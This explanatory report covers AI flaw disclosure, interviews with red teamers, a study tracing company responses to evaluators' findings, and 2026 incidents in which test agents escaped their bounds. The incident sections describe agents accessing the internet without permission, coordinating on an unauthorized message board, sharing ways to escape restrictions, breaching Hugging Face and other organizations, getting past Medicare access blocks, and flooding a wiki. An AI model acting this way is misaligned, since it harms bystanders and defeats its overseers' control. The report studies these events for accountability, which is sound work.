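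Developers can also publish the flaws they find in their own models. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing cases in which its models acted without authorization or evaded oversight. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* called it a step in the right direction but pointed out that the process was internal and voluntary. Because no outside finder sets a publication date, the company decides what to disclose and when.

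### When to publish

The case for early publication is that people can protect themselves only from dangers they know about. The railway could switch off its chatbot's access to bookings on the day it learned about a leak, even if the developer needed months to retrain the model. Attackers may also have found the flaw already, in which case secrecy mostly prevents the victims from learning about it.

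Publication also puts pressure on companies to fix flaws. According to Longpre and colleagues, research on software found that disclosure greatly sped up the release of patches. Without a publication date, companies can easily put off acting on a report. In a case described by Piao and colleagues, researchers reported a weakness in several commercial language systems, received little response, and found that most of the providers had not implemented fixes at the time.

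The evidence on software patches applies only partly to AI. A disclosure deadline works for software because the company can write a patch in time. If nobody knows how to repair an AI flaw, attackers learn the details while it is still unrepaired. Sinha and colleagues therefore expect some AI flaws to need longer disclosure delays and coordination among more parties. A longer delay helps only if somebody uses it to reduce the risk, for example by adding filters or limiting what agents can do.

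Whether to publish a finding also depends on its content. If a model gives bad medical advice, publishing the exact prompts helps users and researchers more than it helps criminals. Publishing a universal jailbreak that produces accurate instructions for a biological weapon helps criminals more, because it could cut the next attacker's work from hours to minutes. With open models, the danger continues after the developer releases a repaired version, because old copies remain in use.

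Partial publication is usually best in such cases. A notice can list which systems have the flaw, how serious it is, how often the attack worked and what deployers should do, without including the working input. This gives the railway enough information to act and creates some pressure for a repair, because customers can ask when it will arrive.

One drawback is that readers can't check the claim. A developer could hide an embarrassing flaw by calling the details dangerous, and a researcher could exaggerate a flaw that nobody else is allowed to examine. Giving the full details to the coordination centre, or to an independent evaluator who can repeat the tests, would reduce both risks. Another drawback is that a skilled attacker might reconstruct the method from the notice. A notice about a weapons-related jailbreak should therefore leave out hints about the technique as well as the prompt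 itself.

For flaws that companies can repair, a fixed disclosure date with limited extensions seems sensible, because the deadline can push them to make the repair. For dangerous flaws that nobody can repair, the centre could publish the warning on the normal date and review every few months whether the details still need to stay secret. That review should involve someone other than the developer, which has its own reasons to keep them secret.

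## What interviews and public records show about the fate of findings

A company may receive a good report of a flaw and still not fix it. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle that can inform a release decision, in which evaluators test, the developer makes fixes, and evaluators test again. Some researchers have asked testers whether their work follows this cycle, and others have searched public documents for signs that companies acted on outsiders' findings.

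### Testers inside companies

*Organization Matters* reports the most detailed interviews. Three researchers at Syracuse University spoke to 17 people in China who attack generative AI systems or do closely related work. They found the first participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to recommend others. Ten participants worked for technology companies (two of them as outsourced testers), five were university researchers and two worked on government projects. More than half had been red teaming for less than a year, and only one was a product manager. The researchers used the first two interviews to refine their questions, so some of the paper's counts are out of 15. Two coders began independently and settled their differences by discussion. They sorted 266 codes into 31 categories and drew the main themes from those.

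Eleven participants said that red teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four said that it came just before release. The four may be among the eleven. At that stage, fixing a flaw in the basic design means rebuilding software that managers thought was finished.

*Organization Matters* calls what tends to follow "organizational resistance." One outsourced tester's team, working on weather-prediction software, paused sensors linked to the AI system and produced false information about weather disasters. The managers first thought the false disasters might make good social media promotion, but later they were furious and ordered the team to stop the attacks. The weakness was in the system's architecture, and the defence team could not fix it. Another outsourced tester recalled that on the fifth day of testing, his boss hinted that the testers should let the defenders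 win to avoid trouble later.

Both men did outsourced work, where the testers' employer may need to keep a client happy, so the pressure may take a different form in-house. An engineer who tested a virtual try-on app for clothes and make-up described a milder conflict. Early results fell short of Apple's App Store requirements, and colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. Her team's findings carried some weight because the company needed Apple's approval.

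The paper calls fixing only the worst problems "organizational mediocrity". An engineer at an e-commerce company said that her employer wouldn't be the least compliant on AI safety but would "aim to be the second least". She reasoned that regulators rarely single out one company when violations are common, and that the safest company gives its customers a worse experience. Other participants worked from lists of banned words. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether it would repeat any of them. At a social media company, four people divided such a list among themselves. Testers with this task can report banned words, but they haven't been asked to check for other problems, such as misleading advice. The lists partly reflect Chinese content rules, so this exact practice may be less common elsewhere, but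 doing only what the regulator checks is probably just as common.

The third problem, inertia, keeps testers from finding flaws in the first place. One participant explained that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for bugs where those colleagues expect them. They can then miss flaws elsewhere.

Some companies did better. During tests of an AI therapy product, one team arranged for a counsellor to see users who showed signs of distress, and the engineer who described this called it a duty.

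*Organization Matters* recommends red teaming from the earliest design stage, when changes are cheaper. That would help with flaws like the one in the weather software. A late test would still be needed, because people use the finished product, and starting early wouldn't do much about a boss who wants the defenders to win.

These interviews are good evidence that companies sometimes fail to act on findings, but they can't show how often. Participants recommended by other participants may share the same complaints, and the managers they described didn't get to give their side.

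### Researchers who build the tests

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed researchers who work earlier in the process, writing or reusing the collections of prompts that red teams run. They found 107 suitable people through two public repositories, Hugging Face and Papers with Code. They ranked these candidates by downloads, GitHub stars and citations, and invited the top 76. The 22 who accepted lived in eight countries, and 15 were PhD students. Each interview took 40 to 60 minutes.

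Twenty of the 22 participants thought of red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. They judged the search by its attack success rate, how much of the space it covered and how varied the prompts were. The other two treated red teaming as the detection of unacceptable content and scored it against predefined labels. None of these measures depends on whether anyone fixes the flaws, so a PhD student who publishes a new set of prompts has succeeded by the field's usual standards even if every model still fails on it a year later. Several participants did care about fixes. One complained that many attack methods capture only narrow behaviours and was looking for ways to find and fix flaws at scale.

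Only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to an interview, compared with 19 of the other 60. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note that red teaming in companies often takes place in confidential settings, which may explain part of the difference. With so few industry interviews, the study provides little evidence about what companies do with results.

### Who can stop a release

In several organizations described in *Organization Matters*, the same people attack the system and propose the repairs. One safety researcher said he ends his working day by writing a report and sending the problems and his suggestions to "relevant departments". This leaves open which department has to act. The testers also tend to be outnumbered and junior. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side, and another red team consisted of four part-time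 interns. None of the accounts describes a tester stopping a release, although the managers in them can stop a test.

The largest developers publish documents that should make such powers clear. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index*. The 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts did the grading, and no company scored above a C+ overall. Five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had published a safety framework, which sets out the risks a developer tracks and what it will do about them.

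| Company | What the index reports about authority over releases |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Has a Responsible Scaling Officer and provides for outside review of its risk reports |
| OpenAI | Has a Safety Advisory Group, which the company's leadership can override |
| Google DeepMind | Doesn't make clear which internal body could halt deployment against the executives' wishes |
| Meta | Specifies no board power over deployment decisions |
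| xAI | Defines no decision-making authority and has no procedure linking a breached risk threshold to a deployment decision |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | Had published no framework |

If a tester at OpenAI finds something alarming, the advisory group may take it up, but the group doesn't make the final decision. It is hard to tell from xAI's published documents who would decide there. Reviewers also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

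Responsibility for individual risks can be just as vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored published frameworks item by item. The scores include 0% for naming a person responsible for each key risk and 0% for promising that outside evaluators can write up their results without interference.

A company can interfere with outside testers' findings without censoring anyone, by writing the reports itself. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), outside testers paid by Google DeepMind handed over their analyses and raw data, and the company's own experts then rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. Those experts may well be better placed to judge severity, since they know the product and its safeguards, but this arrangement lets the company being tested decide how serious a finding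 is.

The index is a limited measure of safety because its grades partly reward agreement and cooperation with the institute. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, and another is whether it answered the institute's own survey. The facts in the table don't depend on the grades, though they may have changed since June. NPR reported that executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a document in September 2026 promising to work with an external auditor or evaluator. The evaluators NPR interviewed still described their relationship with the companies they assess as lopsided because no uniform rules apply.

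### Tracing 1,120 findings

Stephen Casper and three co-authors tried to trace what happened after outsiders reported problems. Harvard Kennedy School's Belfer Center published their study, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, on 18 November 2026. The researchers collected reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations, listed the findings in each and narrowed the list in stages.

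| Stage | Number | What qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 449 | Evaluations of frontier AI published between March 2023 and August 2026 |
| Findings | 1,120 | Distinct findings about frontier models |
| Adverse findings | 211 | Empirical results about an identifiable model or developer that may point to a credible safety hazard, as developers' own safety frameworks define one |
| Significant risks | 179 | Adverse findings that met criteria set in advance |
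| Significant risks with a qualifying response | 25 | The company had documented a specific and proportionate response |
| Significant risks without one | 154 | No such response on the public record |

Of the significant-risk findings, 86% had no qualifying response. To qualify, a response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and attribute it explicitly.

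These rules exclude many developer responses. Suppose an evaluator shows that the model behind the railway chatbot reveals other passengers' travel dates. A mention of "improved privacy protections" in the developer's next release notes doesn't count, because it is vague and doesn't link the change to any finding. A private email thanking the evaluator doesn't count either, even if the developer repaired the model the same afternoon. The response counts if the notes explain which safeguard the developer added and name the evaluator's report as the reason, and if the safeguard is proportionate to the risk.

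Using the developers' own frameworks to select findings makes the result harder for companies to dismiss, because the frameworks cover hazards the companies say they care about. But it also excludes harms outside those frameworks. For example, a finding that a model gives worse refund advice to people who write poor English would probably never reach the last stages.

Requiring an identifiable model or developer also excludes some findings. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) describes how the UK government's institute published findings on four leading models without naming them. Nobody can match an anonymous finding to a company's repair. Government institutes often work with the companies' cooperation before release, when repairs are probably most likely. Leaving out anonymous and unpublished findings could therefore make companies look less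 responsive than they are. On the other hand, published findings may get more attention than private ones because publication puts pressure on a company.

Coders also had to judge which responses were specific and proportionate, and other coders might be more generous. But they would have to reclassify 65 of the 154 findings before the share without a response fell below half. Timing could also matter, because findings published in the summer of 2026 had been public for only a few months when the study appeared.

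The Belfer Center team also documented some uptake by policymakers for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, about 19%. Only one of the 40 cases involved binding action. The 19% figure isn't directly comparable with the 14% of significant risks that got a company response, because it covers the wider set of findings.

The study ends by comparing AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. That seems likely at least for documentation, since a company that must answer a finding in writing will leave a record. A comparison of industries is weaker evidence that these mechanisms would also lead to more repairs.

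### Repairs that nobody recorded

The Belfer Center team concludes only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in a way outsiders can attribute and verify. The 86% should therefore not be read as the share of findings that companies ignored.

Let q be the share of the 154 findings without a documented response that companies repaired anyway. If the 25 documented responses all worked, the share of significant-risk findings repaired is

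(25 + 154q) / 179

If q = 0, companies repaired 14% of the findings. If q = 0.5, they repaired 57%, and if q = 0.9, 91%. The public record is consistent with all three values. The true share could even be lower than 14%, because a company can document a safeguard that doesn't work, and outsiders can't always check whether it does, as with OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5.

Companies can have respectable reasons for not disclosing what they did about a finding. A precise description of a repair can show attackers what to try next. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential, so they think public transparency alone can't close the gap. A developer may also be unable to say whether a particular report led to a fix, because it had found the same flaw itself a month earlier or trained a new model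 on thousands of reports at once. One less respectable reason, mentioned in *Organization Matters*, is fear of damage to the company's reputation.

These outcomes look the same to an outside evaluator. Suppose she tries her old messages on the railway chatbot a year later and it no longer reveals travel dates. The developer may have retrained the model because of her report, the software firm may have restricted the database, or a new version of the model may have lost the flaw by accident. The flaw may also still be there, hidden by a filter that matches her exact wording.

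Better access would help outside evaluators learn why an attack fails. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* found that they mostly test models with the safeguards already in place. They can see that an attack fails, but not whether the model has improved or a filter has caught the attack. The paper recommends that companies publish results from before and after they add safeguards or, where publishing would be dangerous, give the details to a government institute that could verify them.

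Retesting could narrow the range for q. An independent group could draw 30 of the 154 findings at random and repeat the original tests. If half of those attacks still worked, the share still working among all 154 would probably be between about a third and two thirds. However, some of the models from 2023 are no longer available, and testers wouldn't learn why an attack failed. Companies could help with little effort by citing outsiders' flaw reports in their release notes.

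### What companies disclose at all

Auditors of published documents face the same ambiguity. The Future of Life Institute writes that companies control what they disclose, so it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. The institute can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Only five of the nine companies returned its 2026 survey.

The leading companies mostly disclose how they test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind document how they evaluate models for dangerous abilities, and they use outside testers and bug bounties. They disclose less of the information that would help someone trace what happens to a finding. Almost no company obtains an independent review of its safety evaluations. The developer often pays for outside tests, and several companies reveal little about whether the testers are free to publish. Only two of the nine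 companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published a whistleblowing policy, which matters to an employee whose manager has suppressed a finding. Even the better policies score at or near zero on some aspects of how complaints are handled, such as standards for investigating them.

Companies outside the AI industry disclose less. *Unmitigated?* (2026) examined the world's 100 largest companies and found that 32% did not publicly acknowledge any risk from AI. It estimates that the share is 62% among the 1,000 largest (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%). Developers of general-purpose AI were also selective: 85% acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. These figures don't show neglect, because a company can know about a risk without writing about it. But if the railway has never mentioned AI risks, a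 tester who finds a flaw in its chatbot can't look up how the railway dealt with it. *Unmitigated?* recommends that companies state which risks they face and which mitigation addresses each one.

### Where the interviews and the records agree

Interviews and published documents both show that some testing happens late. Most of the testers in *Organization Matters* started testing after the product existed. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing was complete only "after some period of broad internal use". No other company disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use, so the others may do better or worse.

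The studies also agree that the people who find flaws rarely decide what happens next. The weather-software managers could halt an attack they disliked, and OpenAI's leadership can overrule its advisory group. These organizations are in different countries and have very different resources, which makes it more plausible that the pattern is general. However, none of these studies followed a single finding from a tester's notes through a company's decision to the public record.

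The interviews also suggest that the public records are incomplete. The engineer on the try-on app described colleagues who attacked it, found the problem and worked out how to fix it as part of their daily work. A public count of company responses would include neither their repairs nor the flaw in the weather software, which the defence team could not repair and the testers had orders to leave alone.

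## Incidents of 2026 caused by AI testing, and when they were disclosed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The reports on the attack nearly trace one finding from the people who discovered it to the public record, which none of the interviews or counts did. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that agents under test were reaching the internet without permission. The tests continued, and the attack came about six weeks later.

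Agents from Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems without authorization during tests. When an event's exact date isn't public, the table gives the latest date that fits what is known.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public learned | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Late May for the internet access, 20 July for the attack | 16 July for the attack, 21 July for OpenAI's role | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
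| OpenAI's agents probe Hugging Face for weaknesses | From 13 May | Partly by 26 August | After 26 August | An independent researcher |
| OpenAI's agents fill a German wiki with posts | By August | Reportedly weeks before 5 September | 4 September | Outside researchers |
| An OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 26 September | By early October | OpenAI and Australian officials |
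| Anthropic's models breach three organizations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| A Meta model breaches an outside organization | By August | By August | August | Meta |

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. It had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use, to measure the models' full abilities. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

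OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the incident on a message board they had set up without permission. Agents that got stuck looked for solutions on other companies' systems. Most of them already had the hidden answer but thought the scoring would reject it unless they had also exploited the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the scoring did not check for this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

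OpenAI had a chance to stop the tests a week before the attack. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage in its research infrastructure, and the next day staff opened a security incident. They closed the weakness they knew about, rebuilt the affected service and let the tests resume, and by 8 July the agents were online again. The people leading the response didn't know about the message board, although the internal team had seen signs of it in May.

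The intrusion into Hugging Face began on 11 July. In less than 13 hours the agents went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access in several server clusters, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. By 13 July they had taken credentials, private data and source code.

Hugging Face detected the attack without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company closed the flaws the attackers had used, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. It disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July and advised users to replace their access tokens. By then it had worked out that an AI agent was responsible, but it didn't know whose.

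Safeguards on other companies' models slowed the investigation. Hugging Face wanted to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, instead. Measuring safety by refusal rate would have counted the blocked requests as safe behaviour.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, a monitoring alert led OpenAI staff to agents that were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and called the company, which had been investigating the same attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials when OpenAI asked it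 to.

OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. It stopped the test and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July it found another version still running. It also told the software maker JFrog about flaws in a JFrog product that the agents had exploited, and helped check the patches. Those flaws went through ordinary coordinated disclosure, but there was no comparable procedure or patch for the models' tendency to attack outsiders.

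A fuller account took five more weeks. Hugging Face published a technical post-mortem in late July, with contributions from OpenAI, and OpenAI gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report, and the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked the two organizations to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warning signs in May and the alert on 19 July.

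### What rests on the companies' word

The basic facts of the attack are well established because two companies with different interests reached them from separate evidence. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found. In its investigation, Hugging Face also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents had used for storage.

The evidence about the agents' aim is also fairly good. OpenAI said the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, and Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's post-mortem, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Even so, Hugging Face had to rebuild its servers.

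Other claims need more caution. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true of the 19 July alert about OpenAI's own systems, but by then Hugging Face had contained the attack and published its notice. OpenAI also says that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. To check that, outsiders would need access to both the safeguards and the agents' records.

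A Reuters report in Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems* cited anonymous people familiar with the investigation, who said an agent had left notes explaining how others could escape OpenAI's restrictions. One of them said monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" but didn't identify them. Its August report later confirmed that agents had shared such methods on the message board, which makes the claim about the notes more believable but not the claim about monitoring.

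By August OpenAI was more candid about its mistakes. In *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Metz and Stone quote its admission that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the company also admitted that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important. These admissions are stronger evidence than the company's reassurances because OpenAI had reason not to make them.

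### Medicare, Anthropic and Meta

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated access blocks on the country's Medicare statistics service, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. Australian officials said that the agent opened public and nonpublic files and wrote files to an internal server. They knew of no access to personal Medicare information. The agent's task wasn't a test of hacking ability, so a developer that isolates only its cybersecurity tests would leave a similar agent free to do the same.

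OpenAI was slow to notify the Australian government. Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that OpenAI had notified four Australian government bodies by 26 September. If one of those notices was about Medicare, it may have arrived up to 100 days after the access on 18 June. Until then, officials who relied on OpenAI for a warning would have had no reason to look for the files the agent left behind.

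Anthropic disclosed its own cases on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that the cases involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. The evaluations were misconfigured and dated back to April, so the earliest breach may have gone unreported for more than three months. Mythos 5 also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Such a package can affect people unconnected to the organization the model was attacking, and those people can be hard to find and warn.

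Meta followed in August, saying that one of its models had hacked into an outside organization during a security evaluation after a misconfiguration gave the model internet access. Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026) points out that Meta's description suggests the company attributes the incident to the test environment rather than the model. But the misconfiguration explains only how the model got online, not why it then broke into the organization's systems, and closing the connection doesn't correct that behavior.

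### Cases that outsiders found

On 4 September the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, reported that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Its pages had since been deleted, and the researchers rebuilt them from the edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

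OpenAI confirmed the case the next day. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a statement in which the company said it had regarded the wiki as similar to cases of misbehaviour it had already published, and that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such cases. The point about standards is fair, but the owner of a website full of machine-written messages would probably want to be told regardless.

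In another case, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees realized its AI was behind malicious activity on RubyGems, a public collection of software packages, only after the Nightingale Collective had found it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* includes this report and describes a third discovery, by the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller. He found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send unusual files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. Two outside experts agreed that the agents were OpenAI's. The researchers who reviewed the evidence stressed that nothing showed a breach at that stage.

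OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the event of 13 May and had told Hugging Face privately about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller flagged. According to Reuters, OpenAI's August report mentioned the theft of one user's credential, but the researchers thought the probing went further. The report's chronology dates the earliest confirmed file written to an outside platform to 26 May, almost two weeks after the files Wiedermann-Moeller describes, so OpenAI's review either missed those files or counted them differently. He thinks that catching the probing in May could have prevented the July attack. That is plausible, although OpenAI noticed unauthorized internet access in May and still did not prevent the attack.

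### Who tells the public, and how soon

Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days after it began. An affected company has good reasons to disclose quickly, since its users may need to change their passwords and it can describe itself as the victim, but it knows little at that stage. Hugging Face's notice mentioned a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and said the assessment was still under way. The access to source code and the full extent of the breach became known later. Hugging Face also couldn't warn others the same agents had attacked, because it didn't know whose agents they were.

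The developer has records that the victim lacks, but it also chooses when and how to disclose the incident. On 21 July OpenAI wrote of a "pre-release model", and a week later it said that this was an internal prototype it had never intended to release. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes aren't a failure of public reporting as long as the company dates them, because readers can then see what it knew at each point. Dated corrections seem well worth the occasional embarrassment, since a company that had to get everything right before its first statement would publish much later.

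Outside researchers can disclose an incident without waiting for the developer, but they can find only what agents leave in public places. The Nightingale Collective could read a wiki's edit history, but it couldn't have discovered an intrusion into a government portal that left no public trace. Researchers also need time to investigate, and the people affected may not know about the incident until they finish.

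AI companies have often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers discovered them, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. In its disclosure framework of 16 September, OpenAI promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". The German wiki incident would be a reasonable test of that promise, because OpenAI knew what had happened and judged it not worth announcing.

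### Where responsibility was unclear

At OpenAI, the employees who saw the first signs and those who handled the July outage knew different parts of what had happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Interviewees in *Organization Matters* described similarly vague reporting lines. OpenAI now plans to specify which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part in a response and who may pause or end a test. The last of these could matter most, because a team that sees agents on the internet in May can't do much about it unless it can stop the test or reach someone who can.

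Responsibility is harder to assign when a developer hires a contractor to run the test. The developer supplies the model and decides which safeguards to switch off, while the contractor may build the environment and control its connections. If the contractor leaves a connection open, it has made the error, but the developer chose to hand over a model that could exploit the connection. Either might reasonably expect the other to be watching the logs. According to Dubach, OpenAI said that incidents involving two outside testers, the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular, were separate from the Hugging Face attack. In its reported explanation, Meta doesn't say who misconfigured its test.

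Hugging Face had no part in the test. Although OpenAI was its customer, Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran ExploitGym and got no advance warning. Other bystanders were further removed from the test. The agents used an application that somebody was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and four accounts, on other services, whose passwords or keys were already exposed online. OpenAI said it would notify the owners of those services, so the account holders depend on the services to pass the message on.

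None of the usual roles covers these people. In the railway example, the developer, the software firm and the railway have contracts that could specify who reports what to whom. But suppose an agent in training got into the railway's booking database while researching train fares. The railway might have no contract with that agent's developer, and its passengers would be even further removed. A safe harbour for testers wouldn't help either, because the railway needs somebody to report the incident to it.

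Hugging Face's systems had exploitable flaws, and some users had left their credentials in public. These bystanders were responsible for fixing their own weaknesses, and Hugging Face fixed its flaws within days. But only OpenAI could have stopped the tests in May or early July.

### How often this happens

Nobody can estimate a rate of such incidents from the disclosed cases, because the companies haven't published the number of opportunities for one, such as test runs or hours of agent activity. To illustrate with two invented totals, 80 losses of control would be a rate of 0.8% if they occurred in 10,000 test runs, but 0.0008% if they occurred in ten million.

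The first count is uncertain as well. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had sent its notices to more than 100 organizations by 26 September. California, which sued the company in November, says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The two figures are compatible, because one agent can visit many websites and one website can receive many agents, but they can't be added together. Neither measures how serious the events were, because an agent that posts unwanted text on a website and an agent that takes over a company's servers might each count once.

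Detection also depends on the victim. Hugging Face had a security team and software that monitored its systems over a weekend. On DSEwiki, nobody publicly explained the 17,000 posts until outsiders investigated. Small organizations with poor logs are probably underrepresented among the known cases, and they are also the least able to repair the damage on their own.

Most of the known cases involve OpenAI, but this doesn't show that its agents are the worst behaved. After July the company began reviewing roughly 50 petabytes of data, and independent researchers searched specifically for traces of its agents. A company that searched less would have fewer incidents to disclose. OpenAI's spokesperson said that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. Disclosures by Anthropic and Meta give that claim some support, but they cover only two other companies, and the problem could still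 be much more common at one lab than at the others.

Better records would help more than a longer list of cases. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that existing reporting relies too heavily on public data, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning and browsing history. It recommends collecting activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools. For example, nobody could have calculated the 93% figure for unsolved tasks from the information Hugging Face had. With comparable logs from several developers, researchers could check whether agents stuck on such tasks are generally more likely to break out, and count the runs in which nothing went wrong.

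## Outside assessors inside AI companies: access and publication terms

Developers are unlikely to publish such logs in full, but they may let outsiders read them on the premises. In an *embedded assessment*, independent evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, documents and staff, usually while working in its offices. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) say this access should match that of an employee who does similar risk assessments, or of a senior alignment researcher (alignment is the work of making models do what their developers intend). The paper appeared in September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to host such assessments. OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations later, so the paper provides a useful standard for judging them.

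### What an assessor can see from inside

Even generous API access has limits. For a June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" variant, the model's raw written reasoning and answers to a risk questionnaire (METR, 2026). This access is enough to study how the model responds to prompts, but not how it behaves at work inside OpenAI or whether the company's monitors would notice if it misbehaved. Although METR tested the model remotely, it had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the results.

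Embedded access can cover infrastructure, such as monitoring systems and test environments; documents, such as agent logs and incident reports; and people, through interviews and meetings. In the Hugging Face case, an assessor with only an API could not have learned of the warning signs in May, while one who attended the right team's meetings might have heard about them before the attack.

Charnock and colleagues claim five benefits. Assessors can examine sensitive systems without the developer sending credentials over the internet. They can study risks that depend on the company's own set-up, and they can follow up a surprising result by asking the company's engineers in person. They may find flaws before those flaws cause an incident. If an incident happens anyway, the contracts and accounts needed for an investigation already exist.

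There is some evidence for most of this. During a pilot at Anthropic, METR found a flaw that it called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. In August, before an investigation had begun, Anthropic was collecting transcripts for METR when it discovered that its own search had missed a set of test runs with internet access. Those runs contained a fourth breach of an outside system, from January 2026, earlier than the three it had already disclosed. Anthropic might have found the breach eventually, but having to hand over the records made it look again. The claim about faster investigations is still mostly a prediction, because the early assessments were short.

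### What the host risks

An assessor on site may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to the assessment. Employees may also tell the assessor things they have never raised with their managers, which helps the assessment but makes it hard for the company to control what the assessor learns. Some of that information would be valuable to a competitor.

Developers also face legal and reputational risks. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could do the same with an assessor's report. While assessments remain voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by refusing one. Assessments also take staff time, which may be a heavier burden for the evaluators than for the developers. Few organizations are qualified to do this work, and people who spend months inside one developer can't test other developers' models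 before release.

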